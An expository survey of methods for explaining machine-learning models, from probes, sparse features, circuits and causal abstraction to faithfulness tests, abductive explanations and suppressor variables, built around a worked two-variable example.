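Different programs can compute the running example, f(x1, x2) = 2·x1 + x1·x2^4, through different steps. Program A computes h = 2 + x2^4 and returns x1·h. Program B computes u = 2·x1 and v = x1·x2^4 and returns u + v. At (1, 1), both return 3, but Program A uses the single intermediate value h = 3, while Program B adds u = 2 and v = 1.

Someone with access to the programs can tell them apart by changing an intermediate value and letting the rest of the program run.

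| Run on (1, 1) | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| First intermediate value | h = 3 | u = 2 |
| Normal output | 3 | 3 |
| Output if that value becomes 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Output if that value comes from a run on (2, 1) | 3 | 5 |

The last row differs because h does not depend on x1, whereas u doubles when x1 does.

An explainer that only calls f cannot detect any of this. Suppose it returned "the model first adds 2 to the fourth power of x2". That is true of Program A and false of Program B. Since f and x are the same for both programs, the explainer gives the same answer for both, and, as with influential training examples, that answer is wrong for one of them. Neither more calls nor derivatives with respect to the inputs would help, because the programs compute the same function. A black-box explainer, which has access only to inputs and outputs, therefore cannot return internal dynamics.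 Relevance scores that satisfy implementation invariance can't contain this information either, because the axiom requires them to be the same for both programs.

The explainer needs the form E(P, x), where P is a decomposition of f into steps, including the parameters of each step. In a neural network the steps are usually layers. Starting from z_0 = x, layer k computes

z_(k+1) = f_k(z_k),

and the numbers in each z_k are the activations. Wolf and colleagues' link between explanations and layers concerns distances between these activations, not the steps themselves.

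Anyone who has the network can print all its parameters and all its activations for one input. The printout would be complete, but for a large network it would contain billions of numbers, and nobody could follow it. Researchers therefore look for a much shorter description, and then have to test whether it is still true of the network.

### Probes and concept directions

A probe is a small model that predicts a property of the input from the activations of one layer. To find out whether a language model represents grammatical number, researchers record its activations on sentences with singular and plural subjects, train a probe on some of the sentences and measure the probe's accuracy on the rest. The explanation is a statement such as "layer 10 contains the subject's number", along with the accuracy that supports it.

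Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, put probes and several related methods into one notation. They define a concept as a function c: X → [0, 1] that gives the degree to which a property, such as "striped", is present in an input. A concept extractor e takes the activations z and should return approximately c(x). TCAV, a method from 2018, uses the extractor

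e(z) = 1 if w·z + b > 0, and 0 otherwise,

and learns the vector w and the constant b from labelled examples. The vector w is the concept's direction in the space of activations. Network Dissection, from 2017, skips this training and checks whether a single channel of an image network already responds to the regions that people have annotated with the concept.

An accurate probe shows that a layer contains some information, but not that later layers use it. If Program A also computed x1 + x2 but never read the result, a probe would recover the sum perfectly, even though deleting that line would not change any output. A very flexible probe might itself compute the property from whatever the layer retains of the input, so researchers compare probes of different complexity or control for how much a probe can memorise.

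TCAV's second step addresses whether the model uses the concept. It takes the derivative of a class score in the direction w, measuring, for example, how much the score for "zebra" rises when the activations move slightly towards "striped". This is the gradient explainer applied to a concept instead of a pixel, so it also describes only the effect of small changes.

### Sparse features

Probes can only find concepts that researchers have thought of in advance. A sparse autoencoder learns its own. It approximates the activations z by a sum

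ẑ = a1·d1 + a2·d2 + … + am·dm,

where the coefficients a1, …, am are the latents and d1, …, dm are fixed directions, usually many more than there are activations. Training reduces the gap between z and ẑ while keeping most of the coefficients at zero. For one input, the explanation is the short list of features whose coefficients are not zero. Researchers usually name a feature after looking at the inputs on which its coefficient is largest. The name is therefore a hypothesis, and they test it by changing the coefficient and observing whether the output changes accordingly.

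Another test is to replace z with ẑ and let the rest of the network run. Kůr and colleagues prove that

error in the output ≤ L · error in the activations,

where both errors are root mean squares over the inputs and L is the largest factor by which the later layers can increase a difference. Perfect reconstruction therefore guarantees the right output. For imperfect reconstruction the guarantee weakens with depth, as Wolf and colleagues' guarantees do.

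The same substitution affects relevance scores for features. Kůr and colleagues point out that these scores describe the output the network computes from ẑ, which may differ from f(x). If every step from the coefficients to the output is linear, three common ways of scoring a feature (removing it, adding it to an empty input, and multiplying its coefficient by the derivative) give the same result. The scores and a baseline then add up exactly to the reconstructed output. In a nonlinear network, the three methods can give different results, as removal and the gradient did for x1 and x2.

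### Interventions on activations

The most direct way to test whether a network uses an activation is to change it. In an intervention, researchers overwrite some activations partway through a run and let the later layers continue. Ablation sets the activations to zero or removes their component along some direction. Patching replaces them with activations from a run on another input, and steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction to them. The explanation is the resulting change in the output, as in the table for the two programs.

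The replacement value matters here as much as the baseline does for relevance scores. In Program A, h is always at least 2 because x2^4 is never negative. Setting h to 0 therefore shows how the program behaves in a state that no input produces. Patching avoids impossible values of h, but the patched and unpatched activations may still form a combination that never occurs normally.

A small effect is also hard to interpret, because a network may compute the same quantity in two places. Removing either one alone then leaves the output unchanged, as with the two features of max(x1, x2) at (1, 1).

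### Circuits and attribution graphs

A circuit is a part of the network that contains at least one path from inputs to outputs and is supposed to produce a particular behaviour. Researchers usually find one by intervening on components and keeping those that affect the behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines a circuit's error as the share of inputs on which the circuit, run alone, gives a different output from the full network. A well-known circuit in GPT-2 completes sentences such as "Anna and Ben found a coin, and Ben gave it to" with the name that appears only once.

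Finding the circuit shows where the computation happens. To explain what each part computes, researchers then have to translate its activations into the values of an algorithm's variables. Méloux and colleagues call a translation consistent if running the network's next step and then translating gives the same value as translating first and then running the algorithm's next step.

An attribution graph, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, describes the computation for a single prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the sparse features active on it and the possible outputs, and each edge has a number for how much one node directly contributes to another. For Program B at (1, 1), the output of 3 would be the sum of two edges, 2 from u and 1 from v. Program A multiplies x1 by h in its last step, so its output doesn't split into separate contributions from x1 and h.

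Language models also contain multiplications, notably by attention weights. The researchers hold these weights fixed at their values for the given prompt, which makes the direct effects between features linear. As a result, the graph cannot explain why the attention weights had those values. Its features come from a substitute for parts of the network, so the researchers check a graph by changing a feature in the original network and seeing whether the later features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

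### Causal abstraction

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) proposes a common language for claims about how a network computes its output. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if its variables match the network's internal states both in normal runs and under intervention.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, give an example with two-digit addition. The hypothesised algorithm adds the ones digits, adds the tens digits, and has a carry variable that is 1 if the ones digits add up to more than 9. The test uses two inputs, a base (27 + 64) and a source (18 + 11):

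1. Run the algorithm on the source and record the carry, which is 0.
2. Run it on the base, but with this carry. The output is 81 instead of 91.
3. Run the network on the source and record the activations that supposedly represent the carry.
4. Run the network on the base with these activations copied in, and check whether it also outputs 81.

The share of such tests in which network and algorithm agree is the interchange intervention accuracy. Perfect agreement requires a value of 1.

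Step 3 requires researchers to know which activations represent the carry. A variable rarely corresponds to a single neuron, so they first re-express a layer's activations in new coordinates with an invertible function called an alignment map. Distributed alignment search, which *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) summarises, restricts this map to rotations. The method uses gradient descent to find the rotation for which copying a few of the new coordinates changes the network's output as the algorithm predicts.

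The choice of map can decide the result, even in the running example. Program B never computes h, but its intermediate values determine both quantities that Program A uses in its last step:

x1 = u/2 and h = 2 + 2v/u, as long as u is not 0.

With (1, 1) as the base and (3, 2) as the source, Program B computes u = 6 and v = 48 on the source, so h = 18. To copy this h into the base, we convert the base's u and v into x1 = 1 and h = 3, change h to 18, and convert back. This gives u = 2 and v = 16, so Program B returns 18. Program A also returns 18 when its h comes from (3, 2), and the two programs agree in this way for every pair of inputs with x1 ≠ 0. Program B therefore passes the test as an implementation of Program A.

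It fails with a linear map. The inputs (1, x2) and (2, x2) have the same h, so copying the corresponding coordinate from either should have the same effect. But u and v are twice as large for the second input, and so is any linear coordinate computed from them. The two effects can be equal only if the coordinate is always 0 or has no influence on the output, and in both cases copying it changes nothing. So whether Program B "computes h" depends on whether the definition allows a map that divides v by u.

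### Several explanations for one network

The two programs show that a function can have several implementations. Méloux and colleagues asked whether only one explanation passes the standard tests when the network is fixed and fully known. They trained very small networks on logical functions so that they could list every candidate explanation.

Their main example is XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One network with two hidden layers of three neurons each contained 85 different circuits with zero error. For each circuit, the researchers looked for logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

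They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for it in the network. XOR has many equivalent formulas, such as "at least one input is 1, but not both" and "the first is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse". They listed 56 and tested two. Both formulas had perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and together they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

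Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from an algorithm to the network rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training one network on several logical functions at once reduced the numbers, but only up to four functions.

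These tasks are unusually easy to fit. Apart from noise, XOR has only four inputs, so there are few cases on which a wrong explanation could fail. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Each of these can be combined with any valid circuit in the earlier layers to form a complete one. Nobody can run the same count on a large language model, so we don't know how far the problem extends there.

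One reply is that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts the model's behaviour and lets people control it. This seems right for an engineer who wants to correct an output. It is less satisfactory for an investigator who wants to know whether a bank's model infers an applicant's ethnicity in reaching a refusal, since one valid explanation might include that variable and another might not.

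Méloux and colleagues also consider stricter tests. In their experiments, preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate, and it seems arbitrary to reject an entirely different explanation because it has one more node. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for all the network's internal states, which includes giving a causal reason for whatever it leaves out.

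### Unrestricted and linear maps

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a more general version of the Program B result. If the alignment map can be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. Their assumptions are fairly mild. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are, and different inputs must produce different activations in every layer. Every output must be reachable from some activations in every layer, and the network must have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

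Roughly, the theorem holds because the activations identify the input. An unrestricted map can therefore compute what the algorithm would return after an intervention, then set the activations so that the network returns the same output. The map can perform all of the algorithm's computation itself. Sutter, Minder and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

The theorem doesn't show that anyone can find these maps, so the researchers also trained maps on real networks. In one task, Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters had to complete sentences with two names, like the one about Anna and Ben. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a flexible nonlinear map, the interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even for untrained models with random parameters. The researchers could also align the algorithm with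 the two smallest models, which never learned the task.

Two further results make the problem less serious. Accuracy was low on test sentences with names absent from the map's training data, which exposed the overfitting. With rotations instead of nonlinear maps, accuracy roughly tracked the 410-million-parameter model's progress at the task. Linear maps are therefore less likely to mislead, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues admit that they have no principled reason to prefer them, and there is evidence that networks represent some concepts nonlinearly.

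*Parasite Features*, which shares several authors with the earlier paper, shows that linear maps can also be misleading. Consider a layer with two activations, d and s. The first records the gender of a sentence's subject (d = 3 for "woman", −3 for "man"), and no later step uses it. The second controls the verb, which is plural if s is negative. Both subjects are singular, so s = 1 for each. Take d + s and d − s as new coordinates and copy only d − s from "woman" to "man". "Man" keeps its own d + s = −2 and receives d − s = 2 from "woman", which gives d = 0 and s = −2. The verb becomes plural, which wrongly suggests that the network uses gender to choose the verb's number.

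Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such a "parasite feature" in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that can add two-digit numbers. Earlier researchers had failed to locate the carry variable with rotations. After adding a linear map on two coordinates, the team could change the carry as the algorithm predicts. But removing these coordinates only lowered the model's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. The researchers acknowledge that a language model can sometimes compensate for missing parts, so this is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model hardly uses them for addition.

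They also plotted the output for every position in the two-dimensional space. In the carry task, one direction separated the inputs and a perpendicular direction controlled the output. For genuine subject-verb agreement, each group of inputs already lay in the region that produced its own output. Such a plot is a useful check that accuracy alone does not provide.

Researchers disagree about how serious these cases are. Makelov and colleagues described a similar illusion in 2024, in which an intervention activates a pathway that is dormant in normal runs. Wu and colleagues replied that an intervention is not wrong merely because it involves directions with no direct effect on the output, and that the resulting explanation can still help predict and control the network. Sutter, Yao and colleagues object specifically to combining two directions that the network does not itself connect. Their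 objection seems sound if the aim is to explain how the network normally reaches its output, but it matters less if the aim is only to steer the network.

### Unspoken steps in a large language model

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a study of its own Claude models. The researchers aimed to identify concepts that a model uses to reach its answer but doesn't write down. Their explainer, the Jacobian lens, takes the activations at one layer and one position in the text and returns a ranked list of words. It reads the activations directly instead of asking the model to describe its own reasoning.

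For each layer k, the researchers computed how a small change in the activations z_k affects the activations of the final layer, at the same position and all later ones. They averaged these derivatives over positions and 1,000 prompts to obtain a matrix J_k. The lens then computes

word scores = softmax(W · norm(J_k · z_k)),

where W is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final activations into scores for words, norm rescales the activations, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The averaging is meant to separate a general disposition to say a word from its use in one particular prompt. Each word also receives a direction in the space of activations.

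On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appeared in the lens at intermediate layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model used it, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the activations and left everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

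Exchanging spider for ant took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than exchanging 8 for 6, which suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then looks up its number of legs. If the "spider" direction had only contained some of the answer "8", both exchanges should have taken effect at the same depth. For the calculation (4 + 17) · 2 + 7, the lens likewise showed 21, then 42, then 49 reaching the top of the list at successively later layers. Intermediate values like these distinguish Program A from Program B.

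The study also shows why a readout needs an intervention. When the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish, the lens showed "Spanish" in all four tasks: naming the language, naming a famous author in that language, continuing the passage and detecting a switch to another language. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the model's internal representation changed the language it named and changed the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in Spanish and detected the inserted French sentence. A probe would have found the language in all four tasks, although only two depended on this representation of it. The comparison used only eight passages, but the effects were nearly all-or-nothing.

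Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether the lens had found the representation that matters or only one of several. They estimated each intermediate concept from average activations, without using the lens, and split the estimate into a part that a few lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 10 to 15% of the variance. Swapping the lens part changed the answer as predicted on 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they also prevented the remainder from altering the lens directions, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%.

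The lens directions come from averages over general text, not from a search for directions that pass the exchange test, so the overfitting in Sutter, Minder and colleagues' experiments is an unlikely explanation for these results. But a success rate of 70% is well short of the agreement that causal abstraction requires, and the study does not rule out that another account of the same computations would also pass. The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. Exchanges of number words often failed, and Gurnee and colleagues cannot tell whether the model handles small numbers elsewhere or represents them in directions that the lens misses.

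Outsiders cannot repeat the experiments on Claude, because the lens needs the model's activations and their derivatives, and Anthropic does not publish the parameters needed to compute them. They can apply the method to open models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on one.

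## When an explanation is correct

For the running example f(x1, x2) = 2·x1 + x1·x2^4 at the input (1, 1), an explainer could return the gradient (3, 4), the Shapley values (2.5, 0.5) or an invented pair such as (−7, 12). All three have the right type, so ruling out the invented pair requires a separate standard of correctness.

Researchers usually call an explanation faithful if it is true of the model, but they test this in many ways. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications relevant to evaluating explanations without human participants, and sorted their metrics into 41 groups. They also name seven qualities that the metrics measure: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency. Most of these are different from correctness; for example, an explanation can be short, or seem plausible to people, and still be false.

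Continuity, the requirement that similar inputs receive similar explanations, can conflict with correctness. The gradient of max(x1, x2) is (1, 0) at (1.01, 1) and (0, 1) at (1, 1.01). An explainer whose output changed smoothly between these points would score better on continuity but misreport the gradient.

The names of these qualities also vary. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) found in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that one paper's "robustness" may be another's "stability" or even "fidelity", so they rewrote the formulas in a common notation based on E(f, x). Many papers use no formula at all. Rawal and colleagues cite a count of about 300 papers that proposed new explainers, a third of which offered only anecdotal evidence that the explanations were good.

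### Agreement between a surrogate and the model

Some explanations make predictions of their own, as a small decision tree does. The obvious test for such a surrogate g is to compare its outputs with those of f. Its average error over n inputs is

(1/n) · Σ_x L(f(x), g(x)),

where L measures the gap between two outputs.

Even an error of zero does not show that the surrogate g uses the same features as f. Suppose two features have the same value in every recorded case, and f returns the first while g returns the second. Then g matches f on every recorded case but uses a feature that f ignores. If the first feature were an applicant's ethnicity and the second her postcode, a bank could publish g as evidence that its model does not consider ethnicity.

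Relevance scores don't predict outputs directly, but we can treat them as the slopes of a linear function and test how well they predict changes in f. Subhash and colleagues call the resulting error local infidelity. It is the average, over inputs x′ near x, of

[ (x′ − x) · E(f, x) − (f(x′) − f(x)) ]².

Local infidelity depends on which inputs count as near, as LIME's scores do. LIME without its complexity penalty minimises this same error, so comparing explainers by local infidelity favours LIME if LIME and the test use the same neighbourhood.

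### Removing the important features

Another family of tests checks whether the features with the highest scores really affect the output. Let S be the set of top-ranked features. One test replaces the features in S with baseline values and measures

|f(x) − f(x without S)|,

which should be large. Its counterpart keeps S, replaces everything else, and measures

|f(x) − f(x with only S)|,

which should be small. Subhash and colleagues describe the first as a check for false positives, meaning unimportant features that the explanation includes, and the second as a check for false negatives, meaning important features that it leaves out.

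In the running example at (1, 1), an explanation can rank either x1 or x2 first. With S containing only the top feature, the results are:

| Baseline | Ranked first | Change when it is removed (should be large) | Change when only it remains (should be small) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | x1 | 3 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | x2 | 1 | 3 |
| (2, 2) | x1 | 3 | 15 |
| (2, 2) | x2 | 15 | 3 |

The gradient ranks x2 first. It does worse on both tests with baseline (0, 0) and better on both with baseline (2, 2), although it correctly describes the effect of small changes in either case. So the tests measure whether an explanation answers one specific question about f, which depends on the baseline.

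Removal also produces inputs unlike any in the training data. If we cover part of a photograph with a grey square, a classifier's output may change because the network was not trained on images with grey squares, rather than because the hidden part mattered. In hospital data, replacing a pregnant patient's sex with the baseline value "male" produces a record of a pregnant man. Rawal and colleagues therefore propose that the evaluation of an explanation should not change if f changes only on inputs that do not occur.

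For example, suppose the only inputs that occur are (0, 0) and (1, 1). The models x1 and x1 + 5·x1·(1 − x2) agree on both. But removing x2 from (1, 1), by setting it to 0, leaves the first model's output at 1 and raises the second's to 6. The removal test therefore gives very different results for two models that behave identically on every input that occurs.

Rawal and colleagues' own test, AXE, measures how well the top-ranked features predict the model's outputs on real data. This avoids impossible inputs, but it cannot distinguish between features that are always equal. In this example, x1 and x2 each predict the output perfectly, so AXE cannot fault an explanation of the first model that credits x2, even though that model ignores it. To find out which of two identical features a model uses, we have to give them different values or look inside the model. AXE seems better for anticipating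 the model's decisions on ordinary cases, and removal for checking what the program does with each entry.

A developer can also deliberately build a model that misleads an explainer.

### Randomising the model

An explanation of f should change if f does. Subhash and colleagues describe a 2018 test of this by Adebayo and colleagues, which replaces a trained network's parameters with random numbers. The test measures the distance between E(f, x) and E(f′, x), where f′ is the randomised network. This distance should be large. Other versions randomise one layer at a time, or train a new network on shuffled labels. When the researchers shuffled the labels, GradCAM's heatmaps changed markedly, as they should. Integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, another gradient-based method, gave heatmaps that could mislead an unsuspecting user. Adebayo and colleagues suspected that some methods partly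 act as edge detectors, tracing outlines in the image whatever the network has learned.

This test detects explainers that ignore the model, but passing it is weak evidence that an explanation is correct. Suppose an explainer computes the gradient and returns the scores in reverse order, giving (4, 3) instead of (3, 4). The reversed scores depend on the parameters as much as the gradient does, so the explainer passes, even though it gives each feature the other's score.

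A correct explainer can also fail a test that randomises the model's weights and checks only whether the order of the feature scores changes. For example, an explainer might score each feature of a linear model by its weight times its value. With weights (1, 2) and input (10, 1), the scores are (10, 2). If randomisation changes the weights to (2, 1), the scores become (20, 1). The order is the same, so the explainer fails, even though both explanations are right about their models. In images, bright pixels can dominate such products in the same way, so the outline of the picture remains visible in the heatmap.

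### Comparison with a known answer

If we knew the correct explanation, we could compare the explainer's output with it. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that this requires knowledge of the model's internal reasoning, which we lack. Researchers therefore use substitutes.

For a linear model, the list of coefficients is often used as a substitute for the correct explanation. The correct answer is then the same for every input, which is a strange requirement for a local explanation. For example, at the input (0.1, 10), with a baseline of (0, 0), the model f(x1, x2) = 0.7·x1 + 0.3·x2 gets a contribution of 0.07 from x1 and 3 from x2. An explanation based on these contributions ranks x2 first, but it is marked as wrong because x1 has the larger coefficient.

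Rawal and colleagues also show that the usual comparisons can miss large differences between models. Measures based on rank and sign give a perfect result to any two positive scores in the right order. The scores (0.7, 0.3) therefore do equally well against a model with coefficients (0.99, 0.01), where the second feature hardly matters, and one with coefficients (0.99, 0.98), where the two features matter almost equally.

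For images, the known answer is often a region that people have marked. But if a network recognises cows by the grass behind them, a heatmap that correctly highlights the grass fails this test, while one that wrongly highlights the cow passes.

Artificial data offers more control, because its designers decide which features carry information about the target (the quantity that the model should predict). *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) lists several such benchmarks, including one that adds artificial lesions to MRI scans of the brain. The designers know where the lesion is, but that doesn't tell them what a model trained on the scans has learned. The model may not use the lesion, or it may rely on traces left by the editing, so a heatmap that doesn't highlight the lesion could be an accurate explanation of a poor model.

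### Abductive explanations

An abductive explanation makes a claim about f that is either true or false. It is a set S of features whose values guarantee the output:

for every input y in X, if y agrees with x on the features in S, then f(y) = f(x).

The set S must also be minimal, meaning that removing any feature from it breaks the guarantee. Suppose we label an output of the running example "positive" if it is above 0. At (1, 1), the value x1 = 1 is an abductive explanation of this label, because f(1, x2) = 2 + x2^4 is always at least 2. The value x2 = 1 is not an abductive explanation, because f(−1, 1) = −3.

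*Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) uses the Boolean function "x1 or x2" as an example. It returns 1 if at least one input is 1.

| x1 | x2 | Output | Abductive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | x1 = 0 and x2 = 0 together |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | x2 = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | x1 = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | x1 = 1; or x2 = 1 |

The great advantage of this kind of explanation is that anyone who can call f can try to refute it, without needing a baseline or neighbourhood. If a bank tells an applicant that her credit score guaranteed her approval, one refused application with the same score disproves this.

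Confirming the claim is much harder. With 40 other yes-or-no features, there are more than a trillion applications to rule out. Cooper and Amgoud report that checking such a guarantee is co-NP-complete. A false guarantee can be refuted quickly with one counterexample, but no known method quickly confirms every true guarantee, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. In practice, researchers translate the model into logical or numerical constraints and have a solver search for a counterexample, which requires access to the model's structure.

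Given a solver, finding one abductive explanation takes only one check per feature. The algorithm starts with all the features, drops each in turn, and puts it back if the guarantee fails. It never has to reconsider a feature it has put back, because a guarantee that fails for one set also fails for every subset of it.

For some models, we can check an explanation without the solver. If raising a feature can never turn an approval into a refusal, we can set all the free features to their lowest values and call f once. If f still approves, it approves every other combination of those features' values too.

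An input can have several abductive explanations. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bank that approves a loan if the applicant is over 20 and wants it for education, or has a credit score above 700, or has more than 50,000 in the bank. An applicant who meets all these conditions has three abductive explanations: her age and purpose together, her credit score, and her bank balance. If she receives only the first, she cannot tell whether her credit score mattered.

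Biradar and colleagues therefore turn the whole collection into relevance scores. One of their methods adds 1/k to a feature's score for every explanation of size k that contains it. Age and purpose then get 1/2 each, and credit score and bank balance get 1 each.

These scores can be zero for features whose Shapley values are not. Take the function "x1 or not x2" at (1, 1), with all four inputs equally likely. Its only abductive explanation is x1 = 1, so x2 scores 0. Marginal SHAP gives x1 a score of 0.375 and x2 a score of −0.125. Biradar and colleagues criticize SHAP because it can give nonzero scores to features that appear in no abductive explanation. That is a fault only if the scores are meant to show what guarantees the output. The −0.125 reflects a real property of the function, since learning that x2 = 1 while x1 is unknown lowers the probability of an output of 1 from 3/4 to 1/2.

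Impossible inputs also complicate correctness. Suppose a model returns "not x1", and x1 = 1 never occurs with x2 = 0. Then x2 = 0 implies x1 = 0, so if the guarantee has to hold only for possible inputs, x2 = 0 is an abductive explanation of the output at (0, 0). This explanation is logically correct, even though the model ignores x2. Cooper and Amgoud call such explanations superfluous.

A single output can have a huge number of superfluous explanations. Suppose 20 features record a committee's votes, a 21st records whether at least ten members voted yes, and the model returns the 21st. If everyone voted yes, any ten of the votes guarantee the output, so there are 184,756 superfluous explanations and one useful one, the 21st feature.

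Cooper and Amgoud discard an explanation if another one applies to all the same possible inputs and more. In the "not x1" example, x1 = 0 covers both (0, 0) and (0, 1), while x2 = 0 covers only (0, 0), so they keep x1 = 0. But finding these explanations is computationally even harder. Checking only a sample of inputs takes much less computation, but then the guarantee doesn't cover inputs outside the sample.

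### True of the model, false of the world

All these tests are meant to judge how well an explanation describes the model. Haufe and colleagues argue that this is not enough for people's purposes, such as finding faults in data and models, making scientific discoveries, and deciding what to change in the world.

Their argument rests on a very simple kind of case. Let z be the target and d a disturbance that is independent of it, and let the two features be

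x1 = z + d and x2 = d.

For instance, x1 could be a patient's blood pressure, x2 the normal blood pressure for her age, and z the excess, which indicates a disease. The model f(x1, x2) = x1 − x2 recovers z perfectly. Its weights are 1 and −1, so the gradient explainer scores both features as equally strong. But x2 is independent of z, so knowing the normal blood pressure for a patient's age doesn't by itself help predict her excess.

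A feature like x2 is a suppressor variable. It cannot predict the target by itself, but it improves predictions by removing a disturbance from another feature. If z and d are normally distributed with equal variance, the best prediction from x1 alone leaves half the variance in z unexplained, and adding x2 reduces the error to zero.

Haufe and colleagues use such cases to test for what they call the statistical association property. An explainer has this property if it gives non-zero scores only to features that are statistically associated with the target. The gradient explainer lacks it, since it gives x2 a score of −1 even though x2 is not associated with the target. According to Haufe and colleagues, LIME, integrated gradients, LRP, counterfactuals and SHAP also lack it. Even conditional SHAP gives the scores (1.25, −0.25) at (3, 2) if z and d are standard normal variables.

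A suppressor can also receive a larger weight than the informative feature. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for the scores in a two-class problem where only x1 depends on the class, but x1 and x2 contain correlated noise. The best linear model gives x2 a weight of −c·s1/s2 for each unit of weight on x1, where c is the correlation of the noise and s1 and s2 are its standard deviations in the two features. If c is 0.9 and s1 is twice s2, the weight is −1.8. Most of the methods studied in the paper gave x2 a non-zero score.

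The score of −1 correctly describes the model, because raising the input x2 by one unit while holding x1 fixed lowers the output by exactly 1. It would be false to infer from the score that x2 is associated with the disease.

Confusing these readings can lead to mistakes. A doctor who knows that age is irrelevant to the disease may reject a perfect model because its explanation highlights an age-related feature. An auditor may conclude that the model discriminates by age, when it subtracts the effect of age and its output is independent of x2. A scientist looking for causes of the disease may plan an experiment on the wrong variable.

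Haufe and colleagues suggest that such examples cast doubt on the idea of a model "using" a feature. That seems too strong, since f depends on x2 and would predict worse without it. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) reaches a more modest conclusion that is easier to accept. A suppressor is associated with the target once the other features are known, so its influence is real but must be interpreted differently from that of a feature that predicts the target directly.

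No explainer of the form E(f, x) can distinguish the two kinds of feature. Suppose that in another dataset x1 and x2 are independent and the target is their difference. The best model is again x1 − x2, but now x2 is associated with the target. As with influential training examples, the explainer receives the same f and x in both cases, so it must return the same scores. A non-zero score for x2 violates the statistical association property in the first dataset, and a score of 0 misses an informative feature in the second. To distinguish the cases, the explainer would also need the data, including the target values, as an argument.

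The property is also only a minimum requirement, since an explainer that always returns zeros satisfies it. For some purposes it is too strict. Suppose we toss two fair coins and let the target be 1 if they land differently. Each coin alone is independent of the target, so each must score zero under the property, although together they determine the target. Haufe and colleagues themselves mention that people hope to use XAI to discover diseases that depend on interactions between several genes. The property therefore suits claims about single features better than claims about combinations.

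Their broader complaint does not depend on this property. The paper that introduced LIME did not define which features would be correct for it to highlight, so "important" came to mean whatever the algorithm highlighted. Haufe and colleagues want researchers to start instead with what a particular user needs to know, state that as a formal problem, and only then design a method and test it against that problem. In the blood pressure example, the doctor and the auditor would have to say whether they are asking about the model or about the disease before anyone computed a score.

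### Explanation questions as causal questions

Karimi (2026) argues in *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* that explanations do have a ground truth, which is a causal model of the relevant system. A structural causal model consists of variables, an equation that computes each variable from its causes, and a probability distribution over outside influences. We can use it to answer questions about what we observe, what happens if we intervene, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

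Karimi sorts the questions of XAI into these three kinds. Questions about how the data are distributed and what factors generate them are observational. Questions about how the model turns inputs into outputs and how its internal parts work are interventional. Questions about why the model made one decision, and why it would have decided otherwise for another input, are counterfactual.

The suppressor example shows what this adds. Several questions about x2 sound alike but have different answers:

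| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How does the average output differ between patients whose x2 differs by 1? | 0 |
| How does the output change if someone enters x2 one unit higher and leaves x1 alone? | −1 |
| How does the output change if d itself rises by 1, so that both features rise? | 0 |
| How does z change if someone alters the recorded x2? | 0 |

The gradient answers only the second question. Much of the dispute about whether x2 is "important" disappears once we specify what changes and what stays fixed.

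Karimi also offers two theorems. The first states that the true causal model is sufficient to answer all his questions, assuming among other things that the variables have no unmeasured common causes. The second states that it is necessary, because any other causal model gives a wrong answer to at least one of them. The second theorem is weaker than it sounds, because it follows almost immediately from his assumption that any two different causal models in the class give different answers to at least one of the questions. It also does not show that any single question requires the whole causal model. Karimi presents the theorems as an ideal to approximate, like the best possible classifier in statistics, which researchers seldom have but can use as a standard.

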